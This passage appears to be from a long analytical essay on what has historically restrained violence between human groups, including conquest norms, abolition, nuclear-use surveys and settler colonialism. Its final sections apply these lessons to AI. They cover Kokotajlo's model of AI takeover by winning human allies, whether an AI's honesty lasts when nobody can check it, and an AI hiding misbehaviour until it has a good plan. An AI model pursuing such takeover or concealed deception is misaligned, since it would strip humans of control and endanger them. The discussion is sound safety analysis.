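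The political scientist Mark Zacher found in 2001 that land had changed hands in about 80 per cent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, but in only about 30 per cent of those since. He found no large, successful conquest after 1976. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the lawyers Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimate that a state's yearly risk of losing land to conquest fell from 1.33 per cent before the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 to 0.17 per cent after 1948. Over 75 years, those rates amount to risks of 63 per cent and 12 per cent. They credit the pact because it led other governments to stop recognising a conqueror's gains.

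Dan Altman's newer data, published in 2020, complicate this. Attempts to conquer whole states have nearly vanished, but attempts to seize parts of states have remained much more common than Zacher thought. Conquerors now tend to seize a small piece of land with few inhabitants and no garrison, then try to avoid a war over it. Altman concludes that states have become warier of starting wars than of taking land. Hathaway and Shapiro can reply that this is still a great improvement on 1928. They would be right, but nuclear weapons and American alliances could also have produced the improvement.

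Russia's war on Ukraine is the hardest test of the ban on conquest since 1945. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with little fighting, much as Altman would predict. In 2022 it invaded the rest of the country and declared four more regions Russian. It vetoed a Security Council resolution against the 2022 annexations, but 143 states condemned them in the General Assembly, and many imposed sanctions or sent Ukraine arms. At the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. Enforcement of the ban has imposed heavy losses on Russia but has not reversed its conquest.

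The ban may also be losing defenders. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return as US president, declined to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally. A year later he said he would not use force, but he still wanted the island.

Even if every state obeyed the ban on conquest, it would protect states rather than the peoples living in them. When Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023, it did not break the ban, because other governments already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan. Nearly all of the region's ethnic Armenians, more than 100,000 people, fled within about a week.

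### Leagues of neighbours

Some neighbouring societies have kept the peace without any higher authority. The anthropologist Douglas Fry uses the term "peace system" for a cluster of societies that don't make war on each other. In 2021 Fry and colleagues compared 16 peace systems, ranging from tribes of the upper Xingu River in Brazil to the Nordic countries and the European Union, with 30 other societies. The peace systems scored higher than the others on shared identity, ties such as marriage and trade, interdependence, leadership for peace, and values and rituals that discourage war.

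The comparison can't separate the causes of peace from its effects. Neighbours who have been at peace for a century will trade, intermarry and praise peace, whatever made them stop fighting. The researchers also chose the systems for their success, so they could easily have missed leagues that had the same features but collapsed.

The Iroquois Confederacy, in what is now New York State, is probably the best-known example. According to its own tradition, five nations agreed to end a long cycle of revenge killings. Fifty chiefs from the five nations met in council and had to reach agreement before acting. When someone killed a member of another nation, the killer's family could pay the victim's family in strings of shell beads, and the victim's family gave up its revenge. The peace among the nations lasted at least until the American Revolution, when some of them fought on opposite sides.

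The peace among the Iroquois nations didn't extend to outsiders. In 1648 and 1649 Iroquois warriors destroyed the confederacy of the Huron, who spoke a related language and farmed in much the same way. They killed many people, adopted many captives, and drove the rest from their land. They then did the same to other nearby peoples. Peace at home may even have helped, since a nation that doesn't have to guard against its neighbours can send more warriors elsewhere.

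### Trade and democracy

Trade makes war more costly. In the earlier example of two groups dividing land worth 100, both would accept any deal that gave the stronger side between 60 and 80. If war would also cost each side 15 in lost trade, both would accept any deal that gave the stronger side between 45 and 95. With a wider range, the two sides are more likely to avoid war even if they bluff or misjudge each other. Trade doesn't make either side's promises more believable, though.

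States that trade heavily with each other fight less, though partly because they avoid trading with likely enemies. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914, when they were among each other's best customers. Using data from 1950 to 2000, the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely. They also found that trading widely with other countries could make such a war more likely, because a country with many trading partners had less to lose from fighting any one of them.

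Democracies almost never fight one another. Something else, such as wealth, shared allies or settled borders, may explain this by making both democracy and peace easier. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that, to explain the pattern, such a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. That makes coincidence very unlikely, but critics can answer that peace and democracy have several overlapping causes rather than one hidden one. The political scientist Erik Gartzke found that the effect of democracy disappeared after he accounted for open financial markets, economic development and similar interests.

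The finding also concerns only wars between states. It doesn't show that democracy protects people inside the country who can't vote, such as the Indians of California.

### Who notices, who punishes and who can complain

The institutions that restrained violence between groups varied widely in size, but in every case someone watched for violence, offenders had something to lose, and the weaker side had a recognised way to complain to people who had to respond.

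| | Who notices an offence | What the offender risks | How the weaker side can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group policing | The offender's neighbours | Punishment by their own group | Through its leaders |
| Calicut's associations | Members, local newspapers | Votes and business | Through shared offices and the ballot |
| Peacekeeping | Patrols | A fight with UN troops, lost aid | To the mission, or as a party to the peace deal |
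| Ban on conquest | Other governments | Sanctions, and arms for the victim | Through a seat at the UN |
| Iroquois Confederacy | The chiefs | Compensation, or renewed revenge | Through its own chiefs in council |

These features can't easily replace one another. Peacekeepers in Kigali could see exactly what the militias were doing. The Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh had the world's attention but no formal way to object. Punishment is usually the hardest to supply, because the punisher has to give something up or take a risk. A trader in Calicut who resisted a riot was protecting his own business, whereas a Belgian soldier at the school would have been risking his life for strangers. Institutions seem most reliable when their enforcers would also suffer from the violence.

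### The Cherokee in court

The Cherokee made unusually good use of another people's institutions to defend themselves. By 1830 they had a written constitution, a newspaper in their own language, and treaties in which the United States recognised their land. Much of that land lay inside the borders of Georgia, whose white citizens wanted it, especially after prospectors found gold there. Georgia declared that its own laws, not Cherokee law, applied on Cherokee land. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised President Andrew Jackson to negotiate the removal of Indians to land west of the Mississippi.

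The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state. Their next chance came when Samuel Worcester, a white missionary from Vermont, appealed his conviction. Georgia had sentenced him to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the Cherokee were a distinct community in whose territory Georgia's laws had no force.

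Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until the following January. Jackson probably never said that Marshall should enforce the decision himself, as the famous story has it, but he did write to a friend that the ruling had "fell still born" because the Court could not make Georgia obey. The Court had adjourned without issuing an order to federal officers, so Jackson had no immediate order to disobey. He had also campaigned for removal and did not want to help.

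Georgia meanwhile surveyed Cherokee land, divided it into numbered plots and gave them to its white citizens by lottery, with official deeds. In 1835 federal negotiators signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority from the Cherokee government. Some 15,000 Cherokee reportedly signed petitions against it. The Senate approved the treaty in 1836 with one vote more than the required two-thirds.

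In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen, carrying out a ratified treaty, forced Cherokee families out of their homes and into camps. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 of the roughly 16,000 people who had to go west died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards, though historians' figures vary widely.

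## Which moral norms have restrained violence between groups?

Many white Americans thought it was wrong to remove the Cherokee. Missionaries campaigned against it, women petitioned Congress, and the Indian Removal Act passed the House by only a few votes. The opponents of removal shared a moral norm, a belief that people must not do certain things, which people may follow even when no one enforces it. But most of them lived far from Georgia and had no use for Cherokee land. The norm could have saved the Cherokee only if the people who wanted their land had chosen not to take it.

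It is hard to tell whether a norm has restrained a powerful group, because people often give moral reasons for what they would have done anyway. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), therefore looked for cases in which a state justified an action on moral grounds and the action left its citizens worse off overall in money, lives or security. Many citizens also had to know this, and the policy's strongest supporters had to bear part of the losses. They found only one clear case in modern history, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

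### What Britain gave up

British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. For 60 years Britain also tried to stop everyone else from trading slaves. It bribed and bullied other governments into signing treaties, kept warships off West Africa, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850.

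About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

Ships, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of the cost. The largest items are the profits Britain lost by leaving the slave trade (0.55 points) and the exports it no longer sold to the West Indies (0.54 points). The estimate therefore depends mainly on how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves, which nobody can know exactly. The lost profits count as a sacrifice, even though they would have come from a crime, because a purely self-interested state would not have given them up.

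The best-known economic explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that sugar slavery was already declining and that ending it suited British capitalism. If so, Britain gave up very little. Kaufmann and Pape consider the claim of decline discredited. Sugar production was at a record high in 1805, and Britain's share of it was rising. Production in the British West Indies fell only after abolition, by nearly 25 per cent over 35 years, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Some economic historians still defend other parts of Williams's argument, but it is hard to maintain that sugar slavery was already declining when Britain ended it.

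Fear that other countries would gain an advantage by continuing the slave trade can't explain why Britain gave up its own, and it is also a poor explanation for Britain's later campaign against theirs. Cutting off the supply of slaves to Cuba and Brazil made sugar more expensive, which helped British planters and hurt nearly everyone else in Britain. By the late 1830s, when Britain was campaigning hardest, the planters had almost no political influence.

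The British public understood the cost of opposing the slave trade. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against it in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Parliament later voted more than once on whether to withdraw the expensive naval patrols against the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols in those votes.

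### Why the abolitionists cared

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but hardly anyone tried to stop it. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and then did nothing. Brown thinks that in everyday life people often hold a value without feeling compelled to act on it. So the spread of a moral belief can't by itself explain why Britain acted.

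Most active abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of Britain's war and possible revolution. Dissenters also resented the laws that kept them out of the universities and many public offices. The aristocracy and Church that upheld these laws also supported the planters who persecuted Dissenting missionaries in the Caribbean, so many Dissenters saw fighting slavery as part of reforming England.

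Someone who opposes slavery to escape God's anger is in a sense protecting himself. But that fear makes sense only to someone who already believes slavery is a terrible wrong, so the fear strengthened the norm without replacing it. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that almost no society would sacrifice so much purely to benefit foreigners. They think a costly moral effort abroad is most likely when its supporters see it as part of a moral reform at home.

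The abolitionists also needed political luck. Before 1807, only about 30 members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to them. They had far more support outside Parliament, where their petitions of 1791 and 1792 gathered about 390,000 signatures, nearly one for every five adult men. Conservatives who wanted to look responsive to the public found it easier to give way on the slave trade than to give more people the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of voters and often held the balance between the main parties.

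The norm therefore worked through institutions, with petitions and elections turning it into law and the navy enforcing it. Without enforcement, it achieved little abroad. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade, because slavers could escape British patrols by flying another country's flag. Brazil and Cuba enforced their own bans on importing slaves only under British pressure.

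### Las Casas and the New Laws

Bartolomé de Las Casas had tried to persuade the rulers of another empire to show restraint nearly three centuries earlier. As a young settler in the Caribbean he lived off the labour of indigenous people, but he gave this up in 1514 and later became a Dominican friar. In 1542 he described the massacres in the Americas to the court of Emperor Charles V. Charles issued the New Laws that November.

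Much of the conquerors' wealth came from the *encomienda*, a grant that allowed a Spaniard to demand tribute and labour from particular indigenous communities. The most important of the New Laws did the following:

- They forbade Spaniards to enslave any more Indians, even captives from a war or rebellion.
- They ordered owners to free their existing slaves unless they could prove a legal title to them.
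- They took encomiendas away from royal officials and religious houses, and banned new grants.
- They returned every other encomienda to the Crown when its holder died.

The last of these would have ended the system within a generation or two. In Mexico, settlers protested, and the official Charles had sent to enforce the laws suspended the most unpopular ones. In Peru, the new viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing them. The settlers rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the conqueror, and killed the viceroy after a battle in January 1546.

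Charles had already conceded what most of the rebels wanted. In October 1545 he repealed the rule that encomiendas would return to the Crown. His next envoy to Peru, Pedro de la Gasca, used the repeal and an offer of pardons to win over many of the rebels. Gasca then defeated the revolt and had Pizarro executed in 1548.

The ban on enslaving Indians survived, and around 1550 royal judges freed thousands of slaves in Mexico and Central America. The Crown also ruled in 1549 that holders of encomiendas could collect tribute but not demand personal labour. Neither reform ended forced labour. From the 1570s Spain made villages in the Andes send men in rotation to the silver mines at Potosí, and in 1608 it allowed soldiers in Chile to enslave captured rebels.

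Morality is harder to separate from self-interest here than in the British campaign. Charles had good reason to fear that the settlers would become a hereditary nobility he couldn't control from across an ocean, and every encomienda that returned to the Crown would have brought him tribute. But the ban on slavery, which Las Casas and other friars had been demanding, offered him much less. The ban may have survived partly because settlers who could get labour in other ways didn't need to fight it. The norm seems to have made a difference, but mainly where powerful people could bear the losses it imposed.

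Las Casas also shows that a person's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account, can grow unevenly. He once proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to spare its indigenous people, and later bitterly regretted it. Winter explains that Las Casas refused to call the killing in the Americas a "conquest" because he thought the word implied a lawful war. But he was willing to use it for wars against Muslims whom he considered enemies of Christianity.

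### Would Americans approve of bombing a city?

The laws of war now forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, a rule scholars call noncombatant immunity. Many people also think a taboo has helped prevent nuclear war, though fear of retaliation could explain much of the restraint since 1945. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but only 46 per cent did in 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The drop could mean that Americans had come to accept the norm, or just that they no longer had to imagine their own soldiers dying in Japan.

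In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a present-day version of the choice the United States faced in 1945. Participants read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but its advance stalls after it loses 10,000 soldiers. The president can either fight on to Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Different participants read about different attacks on Mashhad, and *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017) reports the results.

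| Attack on Mashhad | Civilians it would kill | Participants who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67 per cent |
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 55.6 per cent |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 47.7 per cent |

About 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike, even if they would have chosen differently. The widely quoted finding that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranians comes from this question.

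In a survey by Sagan and Valentino, Americans' support for a hypothetical attack was only about 11 percentage points lower when it used a nuclear weapon than when it killed the same number of people with ordinary bombs. Adding 1.9 million deaths to the scenario reduced support by 8 points. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had not really accepted either the nuclear taboo or the rule against killing civilians.

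Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, thought the original survey's design had hidden the norm against attacking civilians. They repeated one of its choices, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, with 2,500 people. In OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, they report that 57 per cent chose the strike when they had to pick one of two options, but only 46 per cent did so if they had first answered whether it is wrong to attack civilians. When another group could say in their own words what they would do as president, only 34 per cent chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options, often preferring to negotiate, withdraw or attack only military targets.

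These results show that many people who choose the strike in a survey don't want it. They are less reassuring about a real crisis, in which advisers may present a president with a short list of bad options. Even among people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal, 45 per cent chose to bomb the city. In a real debate, other people would also argue for the strike. When Sagan and Valentino gave participants arguments on both sides in a 2025 study, moral and legal arguments had little effect, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. The argument with a lasting effect was a warning that other countries might later use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, which appeals to self-interest.

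Americans are not unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in four countries for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the British were the least willing, and the French were about as willing as Americans. In all four countries, support depended more on whether the weapon would work than on any absolute prohibition. But support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, so people gave foreign civilians some weight.

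A survey of 2,957 Americans suggests that people are more willing to kill foreign civilians when doing so would save their own country's soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gave participants a story and varied the number of American soldiers a nuclear strike would save. When the story mentioned no military deaths, about 14 per cent of participants preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When the strike would save 40,000 soldiers, half did. More than a fifth were willing to use a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

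Participants' choices also depended on which other options they had. Among those who could choose only between the ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million people, 27.6 per cent chose the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, the share choosing either strike rose to 40 per cent. One participant felt bad about the choice but called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". An adviser could therefore weaken a president's moral objections to a strike that would kill 100,000 people by also presenting one that would kill 2 million.

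A president would still need other people to carry out the order. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts asked 750 American veterans and serving troops what they would do if ordered to help drop a nuclear bomb on a city of civilians. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44 per cent said they would obey and 42 per cent said they would refuse. Refusing in a survey is much easier than refusing in front of a commanding officer, as Browning's policemen found. But a norm can stop an attack even if most people don't hold it, as long as the people needed to carry out the attack do.

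A real war with Iran began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans surveyed said it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. Only 29 per cent of Republicans agreed, compared with 82 per cent of Democrats. The war had killed 13 American service members at the time of the survey, so participants faced a very different choice from the one in Sagan and Valentino's story.

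### Genocides that did not happen

A norm that prevents a massacre leaves little evidence, because there is no trial to record what happened. Scott Straus, who interviewed the Rwandan prisoners, tried to address this problem by comparing African countries that had similar warning signs but different outcomes, first in a 2012 article and then in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015). Rwanda and Sudan had genocides. Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal did not, although they also had armed conflicts in which a government could have treated a whole minority as the enemy.

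Straus argues that leaders inherit a story about whom the state is for. Rwanda's first rulers after independence described their revolution as the liberation of the Hutu majority from the Tutsis. When Tutsi rebels invaded in 1990, hardliners could present all Tutsis as a threat to the revolution's gains. Côte d'Ivoire's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had presented his country as a home for many peoples that welcomed immigrants and settled quarrels by talking. According to Straus, leaders who inherit an inclusive story like this find it easier to treat rebels as opponents they can bargain with, and harder to persuade officers and officials to help destroy a minority.

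These countries still had violent conflicts. Mali's army killed Tuareg civilians in the 1990s before the government made peace with the rebels, and about 3,000 people died after Côte d'Ivoire's disputed election of 2010. Ivorian politicians had also spent years arguing that northerners and immigrants were not true Ivorians, so an inclusive founding story can lose its influence. Straus also recognises other restraints. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa farms depended on migrant workers, and French and UN troops were in the country, so it is hard to say how much the founding ideas contributed.

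Five countries are also too few to prove the theory, and a historian who knows what happened in each may find it easy to read the founding speeches as inclusive or exclusive to fit the outcome. The political scientist Barbara Harff provided better evidence in a 2003 study of 126 civil wars and collapses of government since 1955. Rulers whose ideology excluded some of their people were about two and a half times as likely as others to carry out genocide or mass political killing. Harff studied the ideas rulers held at the time, not the founders' ideas, but her result supports Straus's view that such ideas matter.

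### Who hid Jews in the Netherlands

Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, and about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews died in the Holocaust. Some of their neighbours hid Jews, at great risk. The political scientist Robert Braun (2016) studied which religious communities were most likely to hide them. He combined wartime records covering 93 per cent of Dutch Jews with the locations of churches, and worked out who had escaped deportation.

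Jews were more likely to escape if they lived near a Catholic church in a mostly Protestant area, or near a Protestant church in a mostly Catholic one. Neither religion was better at rescue everywhere, so the pattern came from the rescuers belonging to the local religious minority, not from a difference in doctrine.

Braun gives two reasons. Members of a minority depend on tolerance themselves, so they may feel more sympathy for another group under attack. They also tend to know and trust one another and to have fewer ties to outsiders, which helps them hide people without anyone informing the police. The pattern remained when Braun compared people within the same municipality, which suggests that it did not arise just because minority churches were more common in tolerant towns. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from sympathy and how much from the ability to keep a secret.

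Christians in the majority churches had learned the same commandment to love their neighbour, but the minorities were better organised to act on it when the state had turned against them. Norms don't always need a government or a court to enforce them, and Moriori kept Nunuku's law without either. But the Dutch rescuers could only hide people from the killers, and most Dutch Jews still died.

### Norms that permit violence

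Most norms against killing make exceptions for defence and punishment, and people who want to attack can usually claim one of them. Las Casas accepted the Catholic theory that a just war resembles the punishment of a crime. He could therefore condemn the war on the peoples of the Americas, who had done nothing to deserve it, and still approve of wars on Muslims who he believed had done something to deserve them.

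Many of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's experiment seem to have reasoned the same way. A large majority of those who favoured a nuclear strike said that the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. In one version of the story, the United States could end the war without invading or bombing if it let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 per cent of participants accepted this deal, but 40.3 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. A wish to save soldiers can't explain that preference, since the deal would have saved them too. One participant who supported an attack wrote "Kill the cockroaches", using the same word that RTLM had used for Tutsis.

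*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* tested the link with punishment more directly by scoring participants on eight opinions, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. The list also includes opinions on guns, abortion and immigration, so it partly measures conservatism. But Republicans and Democrats with similar scores gave fairly similar answers, which suggests attitudes to punishment matter more than party. This fits Fiske and Rai's argument that people often hurt others because they think it is right.

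Governments could use even the norm against the slave trade to justify an attack. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how the campaign against the trade created one of the first international treaty systems backed by military force, and how ending slavery then became a standard reason for European powers to intervene elsewhere in the name of civilisation. In 1851 the British navy bombarded Lagos, a major slaving port in West Africa, and replaced its ruler with a rival who promised to end the trade. Britain annexed the town ten years later.

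## Does restraint last when one side is far stronger?

Most of what keeps human groups from attacking each other depends on the weaker side having something to threaten or to offer. Deterrence works if the weaker side can hit back. Reputation works if victims or onlookers can refuse to deal with an attacker later. Trade works if the weaker side makes something the stronger side would miss. All three weaken in a power asymmetry, a gap in strength so large that the weaker side cannot deter, punish or escape the stronger. Lagos, for example, had no way to attack London when the British navy bombarded it. This is the hardest case for the hope that human-like AI would be safe, because a very powerful AI's restraint would depend almost entirely on its own motives.

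Fearon's bargaining model shows how little a very weak group can get by bargaining. Suppose A and B are again dividing land worth 100, but A now has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose only 1 by fighting. A can expect 98 from war, so it will never leave B more than 2. If B needs 10 to feed itself, B will starve even without a war.

### Land and labour

A stronger group may keep a weaker one alive because it needs the weaker group's work. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on this point in "Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native" (2006). British officials in India needed farmers to tax, but settlers who came to farm wanted the land itself, and the people already on it were in their way. Wolfe called what followed "elimination", which included killing, expulsion, taking children and absorbing people into settler society. He thought it could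 continue for generations after the first invasion.

Wolfe's best evidence is the way white Americans classified people. A child born to an enslaved mother was a slave and made the mother's owner richer, and Americans came to count anyone with a known Black ancestor as Black. But officials often required Indians to have a minimum share of Indian ancestry, so each mixed marriage could reduce the number of people with a claim to land. Wolfe also thought the Cherokee constitution and farms alarmed Georgians because they showed that the Cherokee meant to stay.

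Critics object that many colonizers wanted both land and labour. The historian Robin Kelley pointed out in 2017 that settlers in South Africa took Africans' land and then depended on their work. Tim Rowse, a historian of Aboriginal Australia, has argued that Wolfe's theory doesn't allow enough for differences between places. Cattle stations in northern Australia, for example, relied on Aboriginal stockmen for decades. The invaders of the Chathams also took the land and kept slaves to work it. Wolfe's distinction is therefore better for describing two incentives, which the same people may have at once, than for sorting colonies into two kinds.

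Being useful is also poor protection. The Spaniards on Hispaniola needed miners, but the native population collapsed anyway. People can also stop being useful. After an Australian tribunal ruled in 1966 that Aboriginal stockmen should get equal pay, many station owners dismissed them, moved their families off the land, and made more use of trucks and helicopters. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but only until it had enough robots to replace them.

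### Conquest by alliance

An AI would probably not start out stronger than all of humanity. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it might not need to be in order to take over. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he cites the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

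In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he thinks the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, and so knew when they could break a promise and whom they could win over. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win a bigger one. He estimates that local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

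People might make the same mistake as the Tlaxcalans. A government that feared its rivals could accept an AI's help against them, and by the time it wanted to get rid of the AI, there might be nobody left to help it. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

Matthew Barnett, who commented on the 2020 post, objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Europeans took much longer to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even if an epidemic destroyed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, a force that could have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people also loses its ability to organise, so its strength falls by far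 more than its population. Kokotajlo added that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories.

The order of events in Mexico supports both Kokotajlo and Barnett. Cortés had captured the emperor and won important allies before smallpox arrived. But the Aztecs drove him out of their capital before the epidemic struck it, and he took the city only afterwards. Albuquerque had no help from disease, but as Barnett pointed out, he mostly captured ports rather than whole civilisations. So Kokotajlo's case for the importance of allies is stronger than his case that small advantages are enough. If Barnett is right, the conquests are mainly a warning about AI-designed pandemics.

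### North Sentinel Island

India has more than 1.4 billion people. Perhaps 50 to 200 Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal about the size of Manhattan. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, and they usually drive visitors away. India could easily take the island, but it has chosen to leave them alone.

Indian law has restricted access to the island since 1956. Officials and anthropologists began making occasional visits with gifts in 1967, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended these visits in the 1990s. Outsiders had already brought deadly diseases to other peoples of the Andaman Islands, and the Sentinelese probably had little immunity.

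The policy has survived several killings. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. The police arrested people who had helped Chau reach the island but did not pursue the islanders. In California, settlers had used much smaller offences to justify destroying villages.

The Sentinelese have no vote, no allies and nothing to sell, and their arrows couldn't stop an army. Their safety is therefore good evidence that people can restrain themselves even when they are far stronger. That safety also depends on Indian law and on officials the islanders have never met.

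India gives up very little by leaving North Sentinel alone, though, and its restraint looks less secure where it wants the land. Great Nicobar, in the same island territory, lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the government approved a huge port, an airport and a new town there. The island is home to a few hundred Shompen, many of whom avoid outsiders. The government says it will protect them, but 39 genocide scholars warned in 2024 that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen.

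Some people think an AI could spare humanity as easily as India spares the Sentinelese. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a billionaire will not give you $77 just because it is a similarly tiny fraction of his fortune. That is a good answer if the AI doesn't care about us at all, but an AI that cared even slightly might accept such a small loss, so a little human-like sympathy could make an enormous difference. The danger may be greater earlier, while the AI still depends on Earth's land and energy and would have to give up much more to spare us.

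### Honesty when nobody can check

Indian officials who left the Sentinelese alone had to answer to courts, newspapers and voters, but a sufficiently powerful AI would answer to nobody. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist and optimist argue about whether an AI's honesty and kindness could last without such accountability.

The pessimist argues that the desire for approval makes people cooperate only while they have comparable power and can shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, for example, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because he might be caught, even if the chance is small. A vastly more intelligent AI could invent lies that nobody could ever detect, so it would have no such thought to restrain it.

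The optimist thinks this misreads the feeling. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. Someone who mainly feared disapproval would feel the opposite. Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, so he fears failing by his own standard, which he can do even when nobody else knows.

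The pessimist replies that such pride fades without real experiences of praise and blame. People often start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if human pride needs regular contact with other people, the optimist adds, programmers might find out why and build an AI without that need. The pessimist doubts that the need can be removed.

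Lee is a poor test because he still faced elections and much larger neighbouring countries. He also may not have been humble, since he jailed opponents without trial. Byrnes's account of his own feelings is weak evidence too, because he is one unusually scrupulous person who has never ruled anyone.

Experiments called dictator games give somewhat better evidence. One person divides a sum of money with a stranger, who has to accept whatever is offered. In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than 100 such studies and found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average, while 36 per cent of them gave nothing. In 1994 the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a version in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and nearly two-thirds gave nothing. So some people share when nobody can know, but many stop. The sums were small,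 though, and nobody gained enough power to ignore what others thought of them for the rest of their life.

Byrnes concludes that pride in one's own virtue can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. He describes two ways someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. They might take up wine because people they admire like it, or they might love wine first, then come to admire other enthusiasts and take pride in being one of them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI, which would start by hating confusion, because the first might only teach it to look honest. An AI that was merely afraid of being caught would wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan.

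Even if an AI's pride lasted, it would protect us only if the AI were proud of the right things. Rakatau was honest in court about the killing of Moriori, and he thought his people had followed their own rules.

### War between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AIs that are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with human goals. He uses Fearon's model to argue that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to reach peaceful deals, for three reasons.

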